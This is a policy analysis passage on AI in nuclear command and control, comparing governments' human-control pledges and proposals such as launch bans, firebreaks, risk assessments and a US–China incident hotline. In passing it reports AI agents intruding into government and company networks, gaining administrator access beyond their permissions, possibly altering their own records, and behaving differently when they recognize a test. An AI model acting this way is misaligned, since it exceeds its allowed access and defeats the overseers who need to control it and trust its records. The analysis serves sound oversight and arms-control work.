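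Identifying who is behind a cyberattack can take longer than a crisis allows. In November 2026 an AI-assisted attack shut down many of the online benefit services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Five days later the government had still not said publicly who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Officials may have known more than they announced, but a nuclear-armed state that feared a first strike would have less than five days to identify the attacker.

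Public knowledge of these incidents might make a rival more willing to believe that an intrusion was accidental. In the Medicare case, Albanese publicly identified an OpenAI agent as the intruder. But Australia is an American ally, and the agent belonged to a company. A rival might be less willing to accept the same explanation for an agent on a military network, because a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a disobedient agent. To convince the rival, the owner would probably have to share the agent's instructions and records, which are likely to be secret and which the agent may have altered. The owner could send an explanation quickly over a proposed hotline for AI incidents, but only after working out what its agent had done.

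## What human control over nuclear weapons requires

The usual answer to AI errors and disobedient agents is that a person will have the final say. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control, but their promises differ. One wording could restrict software that filters missile warnings, while another covers only a leader's yes-or-no decision.

### What the terms mean

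The Arms Control Association quotes a Pentagon definition from 2012, under which a human is *in the loop* if a weapon cannot attack until an operator has selected the target and authorized the attack. A human *on the loop* watches, and can stop, a system that can choose and attack targets by itself. The difference matters most when the human does nothing, because a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead.

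The Pentagon wrote this definition for weapons. A warning display doesn't attack anything, so it is less clear what having a human in the loop would mean for one.

A 2024 American law uses the phrase *positive human actions* without defining it. The phrase's plain meaning is that a person has to do something, such as enter a code or turn a key, before an order takes effect. Not objecting isn't enough, so a human on the loop would not satisfy it. The law applies the phrase to carrying out a president's decision. If a president ordered a launch and computers did everything else, a human would have been in the loop for the decision, but nobody would have taken a positive action to carry it out.

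*Meaningful human control* is harder to define. An officer who approves every recommendation unread is in the loop and takes a positive action, but few people would call that meaningful control. The fullest account of what control requires comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites a 2024 UN report on what states consider necessary. Operators should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to obey the law. They should also be able to use their own judgment, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and switch the system off. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so control over nuclear missiles has to come before launch.

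Russia opposes using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, it objected for the same reason to several similar phrases and to terms such as reliability and explainability. It still called human control itself an important constraint on weapons that use AI. Russia's complaint is fair, since the Arms Control Association also finds no agreed definitions. But Russia's own promise that human judgment will play a "decisive role" is no clearer. Su and colleagues report that some analysts suspect Russia of wanting to keep its options open for military advantage.

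The United States requires conventional weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Su and colleagues call this a lower standard than the American promise on nuclear weapons. Software on a conventional network might therefore meet only the lower standard and still supply information that a president uses in a nuclear crisis.

### What governments have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), committing to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" could include sensors and intelligence analysis, and "executing" could include sending the order and launching the weapon. The text does not mention AI, so it applies to any kind of machine. Its weakness is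 that the three governments did not say which actions are "critical" or who decides.

The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used nearly the same wording but extended it to decisions to *terminate* nuclear use. This matters because a president also needs working communications to stop a war. The Pentagon does not plan a new review, according to *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

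In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the policy in its report to the review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The administration promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", omitting the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the statement as a reaffirmation, and the administration probably meant it as one. But one person somewhere in the process could satisfy the new wording if it is read literally.

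The best-known promise is much narrower. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention how that decision is informed or carried out, though they also called for prudence with military AI in general. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement before. China's official summary of the meeting echoed the agreement, the newspaper Dawn reported.

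Two years later, it was unclear whether either country had acted on the statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks. The points of agreement listed in Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) do not include AI. Trump did say that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

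The American law is one section of the defense act for fiscal 2025, the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It declares that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and names three ways in which it might:

- through the functioning of weapons systems
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities"
- by weakening the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President"

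The section also supports using AI for planning and for making warning and communications networks more secure. It is a statement of policy with no penalty, test or reporting duty. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, therefore overstates the section's effect when it says that the section ensures human control over the final authorization.

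In its 2026 report to the same conference, Russia promises that human involvement and judgment will play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. This promise covers more subjects than any other but is the least specific about what people must do. Kimball quotes a further line calling the approach "an immutable constant". The commander of Russia's missile forces was more cautious in December 2024. Su and colleagues translate him as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", which leaves open whether it could become practical later.

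China's November 2025 white paper says that people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a government can hold a commander responsible for something the commander had no chance to prevent.

India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and says some states have committed to it. But none of the other commitments that the Arms Control Association collected uses the word "meaningful". Pakistan also endorsed the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI, which repeats the broad wording used in 2022.

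### Four test cases

Four hypothetical uses of AI show how much these wordings differ:

1. AI filters the warning data, and a president decides.
2. AI drafts the list of options, and a president chooses one.
3. AI transmits an authenticated order to the forces.
4. AI declares that the leadership is lost and that authority has passed to someone else.

The table gives a plausible interpretation of each wording. Governments have not explained publicly how they would apply their promises to such cases, although UN resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice.

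| Commitment | Filtering warnings | Drafting options | Transmitting an order | Declaring that authority has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | People must stay involved if the filtering is critical | People must stay involved | People must stay involved | Unclear |
| US report, 2026 | A human in the loop somewhere | A human in the loop somewhere | A human in the loop somewhere | Unclear |
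| Section 1638 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if checks on orders stay sound and people carry them out | Unclear |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if a person then decides on use |
| Russia, 2026 | Allowed if human judgment stays decisive | Allowed if human judgment stays decisive | Allowed if human judgment stays decisive | Hard to square with oversight by top leaders |
| China, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if weapons stay under human control | Unclear |
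| India, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably barred |
| Pakistan | Depends on "meaningful" | Depends on "meaningful" | Allowed | Depends on "meaningful" |

The 2022 text seems to require human involvement in filtering warnings, but it can't sensibly mean that officers must look at every signal the software discards, since that would make the filter useless. American radars have filtered signals automatically for decades, and the three governments presumably did not think they were promising to stop. A workable interpretation is that people must set the filter's rules and be able to look at the raw data and turn the filter off. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't require any of this.

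Kimball warns that leaders with little time could receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms. If a program offers three strikes and omits the option to wait, a president who picks one of them has still made the decision, which satisfies the Biden–Xi statement. The 2022 text is stricter because it also covers whatever is critical to informing a decision, as a list of options clearly is. India's sentence would allow algorithms to draft the options, even though its nuclear command has an executive council whose job is to supply such advice to the political council that decides.

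A promise about the president's decision does not cover transmitting the order, because the president has already decided by then. Section 1638 addresses this stage most specifically. A program that carried an order to a launch crew, who then checked it and turned their keys, would be compatible with the section as long as the program did not weaken the check. A program that validated the order and launched the missile by itself would violate the principle of positive human actions, even if the order came from a living president.

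### When a machine declares the leadership lost

All five functions of nuclear command and control depend on somebody already holding authority. Deciding who holds it is a matter for continuity of government, and none of the commitments in the table covers succession.

The Biden–Xi statement therefore allows a machine to declare that authority has passed, provided that the successor is a person and decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Perimeter system would have met this condition, because an official still had to act after the system transferred authority.

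The answer is less certain under the other texts. The American report of 2026 protects "the President's decisions", but in this case the machine is deciding who counts as president. India's promise may fit this case better because it covers all decisions "regarding nuclear weapons", which could include a decision about who commands them. Britain's 2022 promise to maintain human *political* control of its nuclear weapons "at all times" fits best, since a machine that moved authority from one person to another would be exercising that control itself.

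A machine that treated silence as proof of the leadership's death could easily be wrong. Suppose ordinary faults cut every link to a president once in 20 years, and an attack kills the whole leadership once in 1,000 years. The machine would then be wrong about 50 times for every time it was right. The odds would be better during a war, when an attack on the leadership is more likely, but more communications links would also fail.

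If the program wrongly declared a president dead and gave a successor working credentials, two people could send valid orders. That would threaten the "never" half of the always/never rule, because one of them would have no lawful authority. If the program failed to detect a president's death, nobody could send an order, and the "always" half would fail.

A safer design would limit the program to reporting facts, for example that every link to the president has been down for 20 minutes. People would then apply the law of succession and issue the credentials. This would take longer, which could matter if missiles were already on their way.

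How much depends on the machine's judgment also varies with how a country assigns launch authority. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, so a program could cause a crisis by misjudging what has happened to one person. In India, only the political council can authorize nuclear use. The question has practical relevance for Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal. According to ChinaTalk's summary, its interview with Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi covers why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

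### Whether a human in the loop is enough

A person who must approve every launch can keep software from starting a nuclear war only if that person has enough time, information from somewhere other than the software, an understanding of what the software has done, and the power to refuse. Some people argue that having a human in the loop is sufficient, because one sensible person can stop a disaster however bad the software's advice is.

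Human control requires enough time to check a warning before a leader must decide how to respond. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds during its May 2025 conflict with India to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to maintain procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with launch on warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave even less time for human judgment.

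New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* plausibly argues that a president with only minutes to decide is already badly placed to compare options, and that an AI tool might help the president compare them more carefully than is possible today. But a president who needs the tool because time is short also has little time to check it. The argument may justify using AI, but it doesn't show that the president would catch the AI's mistakes.

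*Independent information.* Suppose a program reports an attack, and its report looks the same whether the attack is real or not. A president who sees only that report cannot reject false alarms at a higher rate than accurate warnings. Rejecting nine reports in ten would stop 90% of false alarms but also leave 90% of real attacks unanswered. A call to a radar station that does not use the program would help the president tell a false alarm from a real attack. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI shaped their picture of a crisis, in which case they would see no reason to call.

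Even with a second source, a president may not understand how to weigh the first. If a program gives an 85% chance of attack, the figure might come from thousands of real tests or from a simulation unlike the present crisis. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on technology and security, who argues that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and create doubts about the system in an emergency. Such doubts might lead a leader to dismiss a correct warning, and automation bias might lead one to accept a false warning.

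*Power to refuse.* The premise that a human can refuse fails if the system acts when the human stays silent. It can also fail by accident. Software that reroutes messages around damage might treat an officer who will not forward a doubtful order as a broken link and send the order another way, so the refusal has no effect. Similarly, a program that passes on authority after a period of silence might replace a president who is deliberately waiting for better information.

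All four premises could hold in a crisis that lasts for days, when staff can question the software and leaders can wait. They are least likely to hold under launch on warning, when human approval may add very little protection. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". Two analysts quoted by Su and colleagues go further, saying that without benchmarks and rules such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". That criticism is too harsh when applied to automated launch, which even the narrow promise forbids, but fair when applied to warnings and lists of options.

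### The case for a simple rule

A defender of the narrow promise could accept these criticisms and still prefer it, because a simple rule is easier to agree on and to keep. China has accepted the narrow promise, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's collection does not show it accepting the broad wording of 2022. The narrow promise also avoids most of the words Russia objects to, and it does not require negotiators to settle which actions are "critical".

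Leaders also have their own reasons to keep such a rule. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. If so, they would keep the rule without inspections. Although they might act the same way without the rule, it could still restrain a leader who was losing a war and tempted to make an automated threat.

It is less clear that other countries could tell whether a government was keeping the promise. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, puts meaningful human control first among five principles for using AI in nuclear forces, but warns that international verification would be difficult. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program makes the decision inside a command post. The narrow rule would be little easier to verify than the broad one.

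An early draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version did not. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the principle because they feared it would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

Governments can make both kinds of promise. The United States made the broad one with its allies in 2022 and the narrow one with China in 2024. Scharre and Depp, writing in War on the Rocks, call the agreement with China "a valuable first step" and say that much work remains. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) says that agreements must now turn the principle into operational safeguards.

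A government could also put the details into its own policy and negotiate only the short sentence with other governments. That would be quicker, but national policies are easy to weaken. The United States dropped "all actions critical to" from its wording between 2022 and 2026, and no other government had to agree to the change.

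## Proposals for keeping AI out of nuclear command and control

Kimball calls national policies and executive orders inadequate because they can change, and wants legislation and international agreements to restrict AI in nuclear command. Other proposals rely on tests, numerical limits or a hotline.

Even the strictest of these proposals would allow AI software that helps detect missiles, which is step 3 on the six-step scale of AI placement. The proposals differ in what they would restrict beyond that, and in whether one country could tell if another was complying.

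### A legal ban on launch by AI

In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced a bill that would have barred the government from spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The American Institute of Physics's summary, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), lists 25 House co-sponsors, five of them Republicans. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would have written into law the Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. The Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee on the day Markey introduced it, and ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action.

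Withholding money, a common way for Congress to restrain a president, is poorly suited to keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. A ban on spending money to *launch* a weapon might leave the Pentagon free to design, build and test an automated launch system, as long as it never used the system. Enforcing the ban after a launch would be useless.

In 2024, Congress settled for a statement of policy with no penalty. A stronger ban returned in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee's Republican majority accepted this wording, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and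 Chris Coons. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so its supporters evidently see a nuclear exception as compatible with rapid adoption elsewhere.

The ban was not yet law in mid-November. The House passed its version of the defense act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, not because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. After the November elections, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, and the outcome was uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Tim Kaine, a senior member of the Senate committee quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expected Congress to settle the act and the defense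 budget together. If Congress doesn't finish before the new members take their seats in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

The Senate ban would forbid fully automated launch, which goes beyond step 6. Like other promises that cover only the decision, it might not apply to a program that checks and forwards a president's order (step 6), and it would let AI draft the options (step 4).

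After passing the ban, politicians might feel that they had dealt with the problem and ignore the more likely dangers of misleading warnings and advice. Pentagon staff objected in 2021 that nobody in Washington wants to do what the ban forbids. But it could still restrain a later president, who would have to ask Congress to repeal it, which would take time and attract attention.

Compliance with a national law is also easier to verify, because Congress can send auditors with security clearances to inspect the systems. The House and Senate bills would both require the Pentagon to collect reports of AI failures, and the Senate draft includes near misses. Congress could learn from these records that a system was drifting toward a forbidden use. The records would not reassure Russia or China, which could not see them, and the law would bind only one of the nine nuclear-armed states.

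### Firebreaks between warning and launch

A firebreak is a deliberate barrier that stops an automated process from leading to nuclear use without human approval. Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to build such barriers into their command systems, for example by keeping AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and by not letting AI select nuclear targets.

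Physical disconnection might work as follows:

1. A warning program runs on its own network, and its only output is a display.
2. An officer reads the display and compares it with other sensors.
3. The officer reports to senior commanders by voice.
4. If a president orders a launch, staff enter the order on a different system, which has no cable or radio link to the warning program.

If the warning network is disconnected from the system that carries orders, an error in the warning program could still frighten people, but it could not be transmitted as a command. An intruder or a disobedient agent also could not use the warning network to reach the system that carries orders. Disconnection therefore addresses step 6 and the part of step 5 in which an agent moves from one system to another.

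Leaving systems physically unconnected is a better barrier than software permissions. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a shared service in July 2026, and an agent with that kind of access can change its own permissions but can't install a cable. Kimball also suggests automated "tripwires" that would block forbidden actions. These would be useful where two systems have to exchange data, but they are programs that an order would have to pass through. A tripwire that blocked a valid order by mistake would break the "always" half of the always/never rule.

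The most serious weakness of a firebreak is that people carry errors across it. A report that mislabels a convoy of fuel trucks can pass from person to person until it reaches a president, without crossing any forbidden connection. Defenders of firebreaks can reply that their purpose is to slow the process to the speed at which people read, talk and doubt, not to correct intelligence reports.

How much firebreaks help depends on the time available. Kimball therefore combines them with a change of strategy, in which states would give up plans for prompt retaliation and agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. This change would reduce the danger of false alarms with or without AI, but it is much harder to negotiate than the removal of a cable because it would alter how countries plan to fight a nuclear war.

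Firebreaks conflict with current American plans too. The Pentagon is trying to join its command networks so that commanders can combine data from every service. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the program's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Connected networks can give a president a fuller picture, but a firebreak would have to cut or guard every new connection. Cutting or guarding connections costs much less while engineers are still designing the networks.

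### No AI in nuclear targeting

Kimball's proposed ban on AI target selection would apply to step 4. It covers targets in peacetime war plans and "adaptive" targeting, in which planners choose new targets after a nuclear war has begun. On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill to ban AI from U.S. nuclear targeting, but the Armed Services Committee did not include her ban in its draft.

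"Selecting" is hard to define. Suppose an image model searches a million photographs and marks 40 possible missile launchers, and a planner puts 30 of them on a target list. The planner made the final choice, but only among the 40 the model had marked. A ban that covers the model's search extends to step 3 and rules out much of modern intelligence analysis, but under a ban that doesn't, AI may still determine most of the list.

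Governments could reduce the problem by letting software find objects but requiring a planner to confirm each target with evidence from another source. In peacetime, planning takes weeks, so this check would add little delay. During a nuclear war there might be no time for it, and governments would have to choose between unconfirmed AI targets and older plans made by people. The case for a complete ban is stronger in wartime, because the data would be poor and nobody has real examples to train the software on.

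Other countries would have almost no way to check how a state's planners had compiled its target list. The list is among the most secret documents a state has, and an inspector would have to read it to find out.

### A risk assessment before each use

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, proposes that the United States assess AI systems before putting them into its nuclear enterprise, instead of banning every system of a given kind. The memo estimates that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has more than 200 components. It would apply stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation, so a program that models how warheads age would face less scrutiny than one that interprets missile warnings. The warhead program would still need some scrutiny, because a poorly secured model could leak technical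 data about the weapons.

The assessment would include three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents facts when given data like that it would handle in service, some of it highly secret. They would watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they still questioned it. They would also attack the system, for example with corrupted training data or hidden instructions, and observe how the software and its operators responded.

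Several defense offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, would write the standard together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. The memo would also give the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials settle requirements for the arsenal. The council currently has no members who specialize in AI.

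The proposal has an advantage over the launch ban because it could cover every step from 2 to 6. But it forbids nothing in advance, and its results would depend on who ran the tests. Strategic Command would be judging tools that its commanders have said they want. It needs to take part because it knows best how its staff work in a crisis, but an independent office could make the final decision. The Senate's draft defense act would have the Pentagon's operational test office test autonomous systems, though the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

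The tests would also be better at showing that a system is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a tool misleads its operators in 10 of 300 exercises, the evaluators know it is dangerous. If it misleads them in none, they can be 95% confident only that it does so less than 1% of the time. Each significant update would require new tests, and an AI agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in service. A risk assessment is therefore most useful for rejecting systems before a command depends on them.

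### A ceiling on the probability of accidental launch

Each government could also agree to keep the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear launch below a certain figure, without restricting how it designs its systems. Engineers use similar numerical safety targets for reactors and aircraft. The rule would cover every step of the scale, including mistakes that reach a leader through ordinary intelligence reports, and it would not go out of date when the technology changed.

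Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 a year, and each of the nine nuclear-armed states exactly meets it. Over 50 years, nine states have 450 chances to get through a year without an accident. The probability of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^450 ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4%. A figure that sounds very safe for one country in one year still gives the world about a 1 in 23 chance of an accidental launch within a working lifetime. To keep the 50-year risk below 1%, each state would need a ceiling of about 1 in 45,000 a year.

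It is much harder to show that a system meets the ceiling. Imagine that a state has operated a system for *n* years without an accident and wants to use this record as proof. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.9999^*n*. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, that chance has to fall to 5%, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000 years.

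Nine states with identical systems could share the trial and finish it in about 3,300 years. But their systems differ, so they could not pool their records, and a major software update would restart the count. A single accident during the trial would raise the total requirement to about 47,000 years.

The world's record is far too short to show that an accidental nuclear launch is unlikely. The nine nuclear-armed states have held these weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without a known accidental launch. This shows with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below about 1 in 170 per state per year. If the rate were that high, an accidental launch by at least one of the nine states in the next 50 years would be 93% likely. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't show that, and most of it comes from systems without modern AI.

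Simulation offers a way around the shortage of years. Engineers could run 30,000 simulated years in a much shorter time, but the simulation would contain only the crises they had thought of. They could also estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps that lead to an accident. For example, suppose a country has one serious false warning every ten years, its software wrongly confirms one in ten of them, and people fail to catch one in 100 of those:

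0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year.

This meets the ceiling only if the figures are right. If officers trust the software's confirmation too much and miss one in ten of its errors, the risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year. Nine states with that rate would together have about a 36% chance of at least one accident in 50 years. Outsiders could not tell from the final figure what the government had assumed about its officers.

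A treaty with such a ceiling would therefore be nearly impossible to enforce, because a government could sincerely claim to comply and be wrong by a factor of ten. The exercise would still be useful inside a government, because it makes designers write down how often they expect each safeguard to fail. It also lets them compare two designs under the same assumptions, even if they don't trust the absolute figures.

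A limit on serious false warnings would be easier to test than a limit on launches, because false warnings happen more often. About 30 years without one would show, with 95% confidence, that a country averages fewer than one every ten years. But governments would have to report their false warnings honestly, and they could easily keep an embarrassing one secret.

### Published doctrine and reports to experts

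The UN General Assembly took a more modest approach in resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution concerns the risks of putting AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies affirming that systems with AI in them will remain under human control and oversight and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

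The promise of control and oversight applies to the systems as a whole, so it covers steps 2 to 6 wherever AI is part of NC3. The promise about initiating decisions is much narrower and resembles the American ban on launch by AI. The resolution also asks states to "operationalize" human control, which means explaining how they apply it. Most nuclear-armed states have published some promise of human control, but these promises are one sentence long and do not explain how the control is applied.

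The resolution, like other General Assembly resolutions on arms control, is a nonbinding recommendation. Its scope is uncertain. In the Nonproliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If the phrase has the same meaning here, the resolution does not address India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

Kimball proposes building on the resolution by having nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts. The states would describe the AI tools they use in nuclear command and the precautions they take, and discuss further limits. A useful report could be short and would not need to name a supplier or a building. A government could say whether it uses AI to filter warnings, draft options, transmit orders or decide that a leader is dead, and what a person has to do in each case.

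Reports of this kind could be false, and an honest report might help an enemy. If a country admits that it filters its warnings with AI, its enemies learn that misleading the filter could be worthwhile. This risk is manageable if the reports stay general, since enemies probably assume that large powers already use such filters. False reports are a harder problem, but they carry some risk for the government that makes them, because its own officials would know a report was false and one of them might say so.

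War on the Rocks (2026) argues more broadly that voluntary measures create expectations, and that departures from those expectations can serve as an early warning. In its own example, however, the departure came too late to warn of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, in 2023, the year after it launched its full-scale invasion.

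The political prospects are poor. Kimball says that at the 2026 conference on the Nonproliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers secured the removal of every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold discussions on an "urgent" basis. A report on AI would be a much smaller commitment than disarmament, but they would still have to discuss their command systems with governments that want them to give up their nuclear weapons.

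### Red lines and a hotline between the United States and China

Two countries can agree more easily than all nine nuclear-armed states. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for the United States and China. Both had taken part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing that helps inform official talks. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the proposals.

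Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding independently on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments do not use the phrase for different amounts of automation.

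Most of these rules concern AI that one country uses against the other, whereas the placement scale ranks AI inside a country's own command system. Step 5 is the closest equivalent because it also involves agents that act through tools. The rules address the danger that an agent will enter a rival's network and the rival will mistake this for a deliberate attack, but they do not forbid a commander from ordering the same intrusion.

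Entanglement, the sharing of systems between nuclear and other missions, makes the rules hard to follow. An agent permitted to attack ordinary military networks might enter one that also carries nuclear warnings, and the agent and its commander might not detect the overlap. The country that owns the networks is unlikely to publish a list of the shared ones. A safer rule would require a person to approve every AI-enabled attack on the other side's military networks. This would slow cyber operations considerably, so military leaders would probably resist it.

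Jiang's hotline is for cases where the rules fail. In his example, a defensive system responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side interprets the response as an attack. Over the hotline, a government could explain that the operation was an accident, that nobody had authorized it, or that officials were still investigating. The last may be the most useful because a government could truthfully say it within minutes. Finding the cause can take longer; OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

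Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such a hotline would work. Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing military hotline when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She explains that Chinese officers avoid talking to Americans until top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. China had also suspended the hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan.

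This is strong evidence against relying on a conversation in the first hour of a crisis, but weaker evidence against a line for sending notices, because a notice can be useful even if nobody replies. Someone must still receive the notice and take it to the leadership, and the receiving government must decide whether to believe it. That decision may depend on whether the sender shares any of its agent's records.

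The Cold War record is more encouraging. War on the Rocks recounts that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2013 the two countries extended a related system to cyber incidents. They built these channels as adversaries, so hostility alone does not rule out an American line to Beijing. But they took years to develop the habit of answering, and AI could create a crisis that lasts only minutes.

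A hotline for notices would also miss errors that nobody has detected. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. A government that believes a false report would not know to send a notice. It would have to use the line to ask about the report, and the other side would have to answer.

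### What the talks of September to November 2026 produced

Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and China calls it AI. Neither, as quoted there, defines an incident.

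ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. Defense officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the first session of a working group on the subject. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements.

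Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the AI dialogue with China, described its aims in a speech shortly before Trump went there in November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He said they were still establishing the incident channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi.

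After that meeting Bessent announced a broader understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers far more than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. For example, a general who approved a bombing campaign would have been involved even if software then chose every target.

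The understanding has a weaker basis than the 2024 statement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so the public account depends on Bessent's description. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

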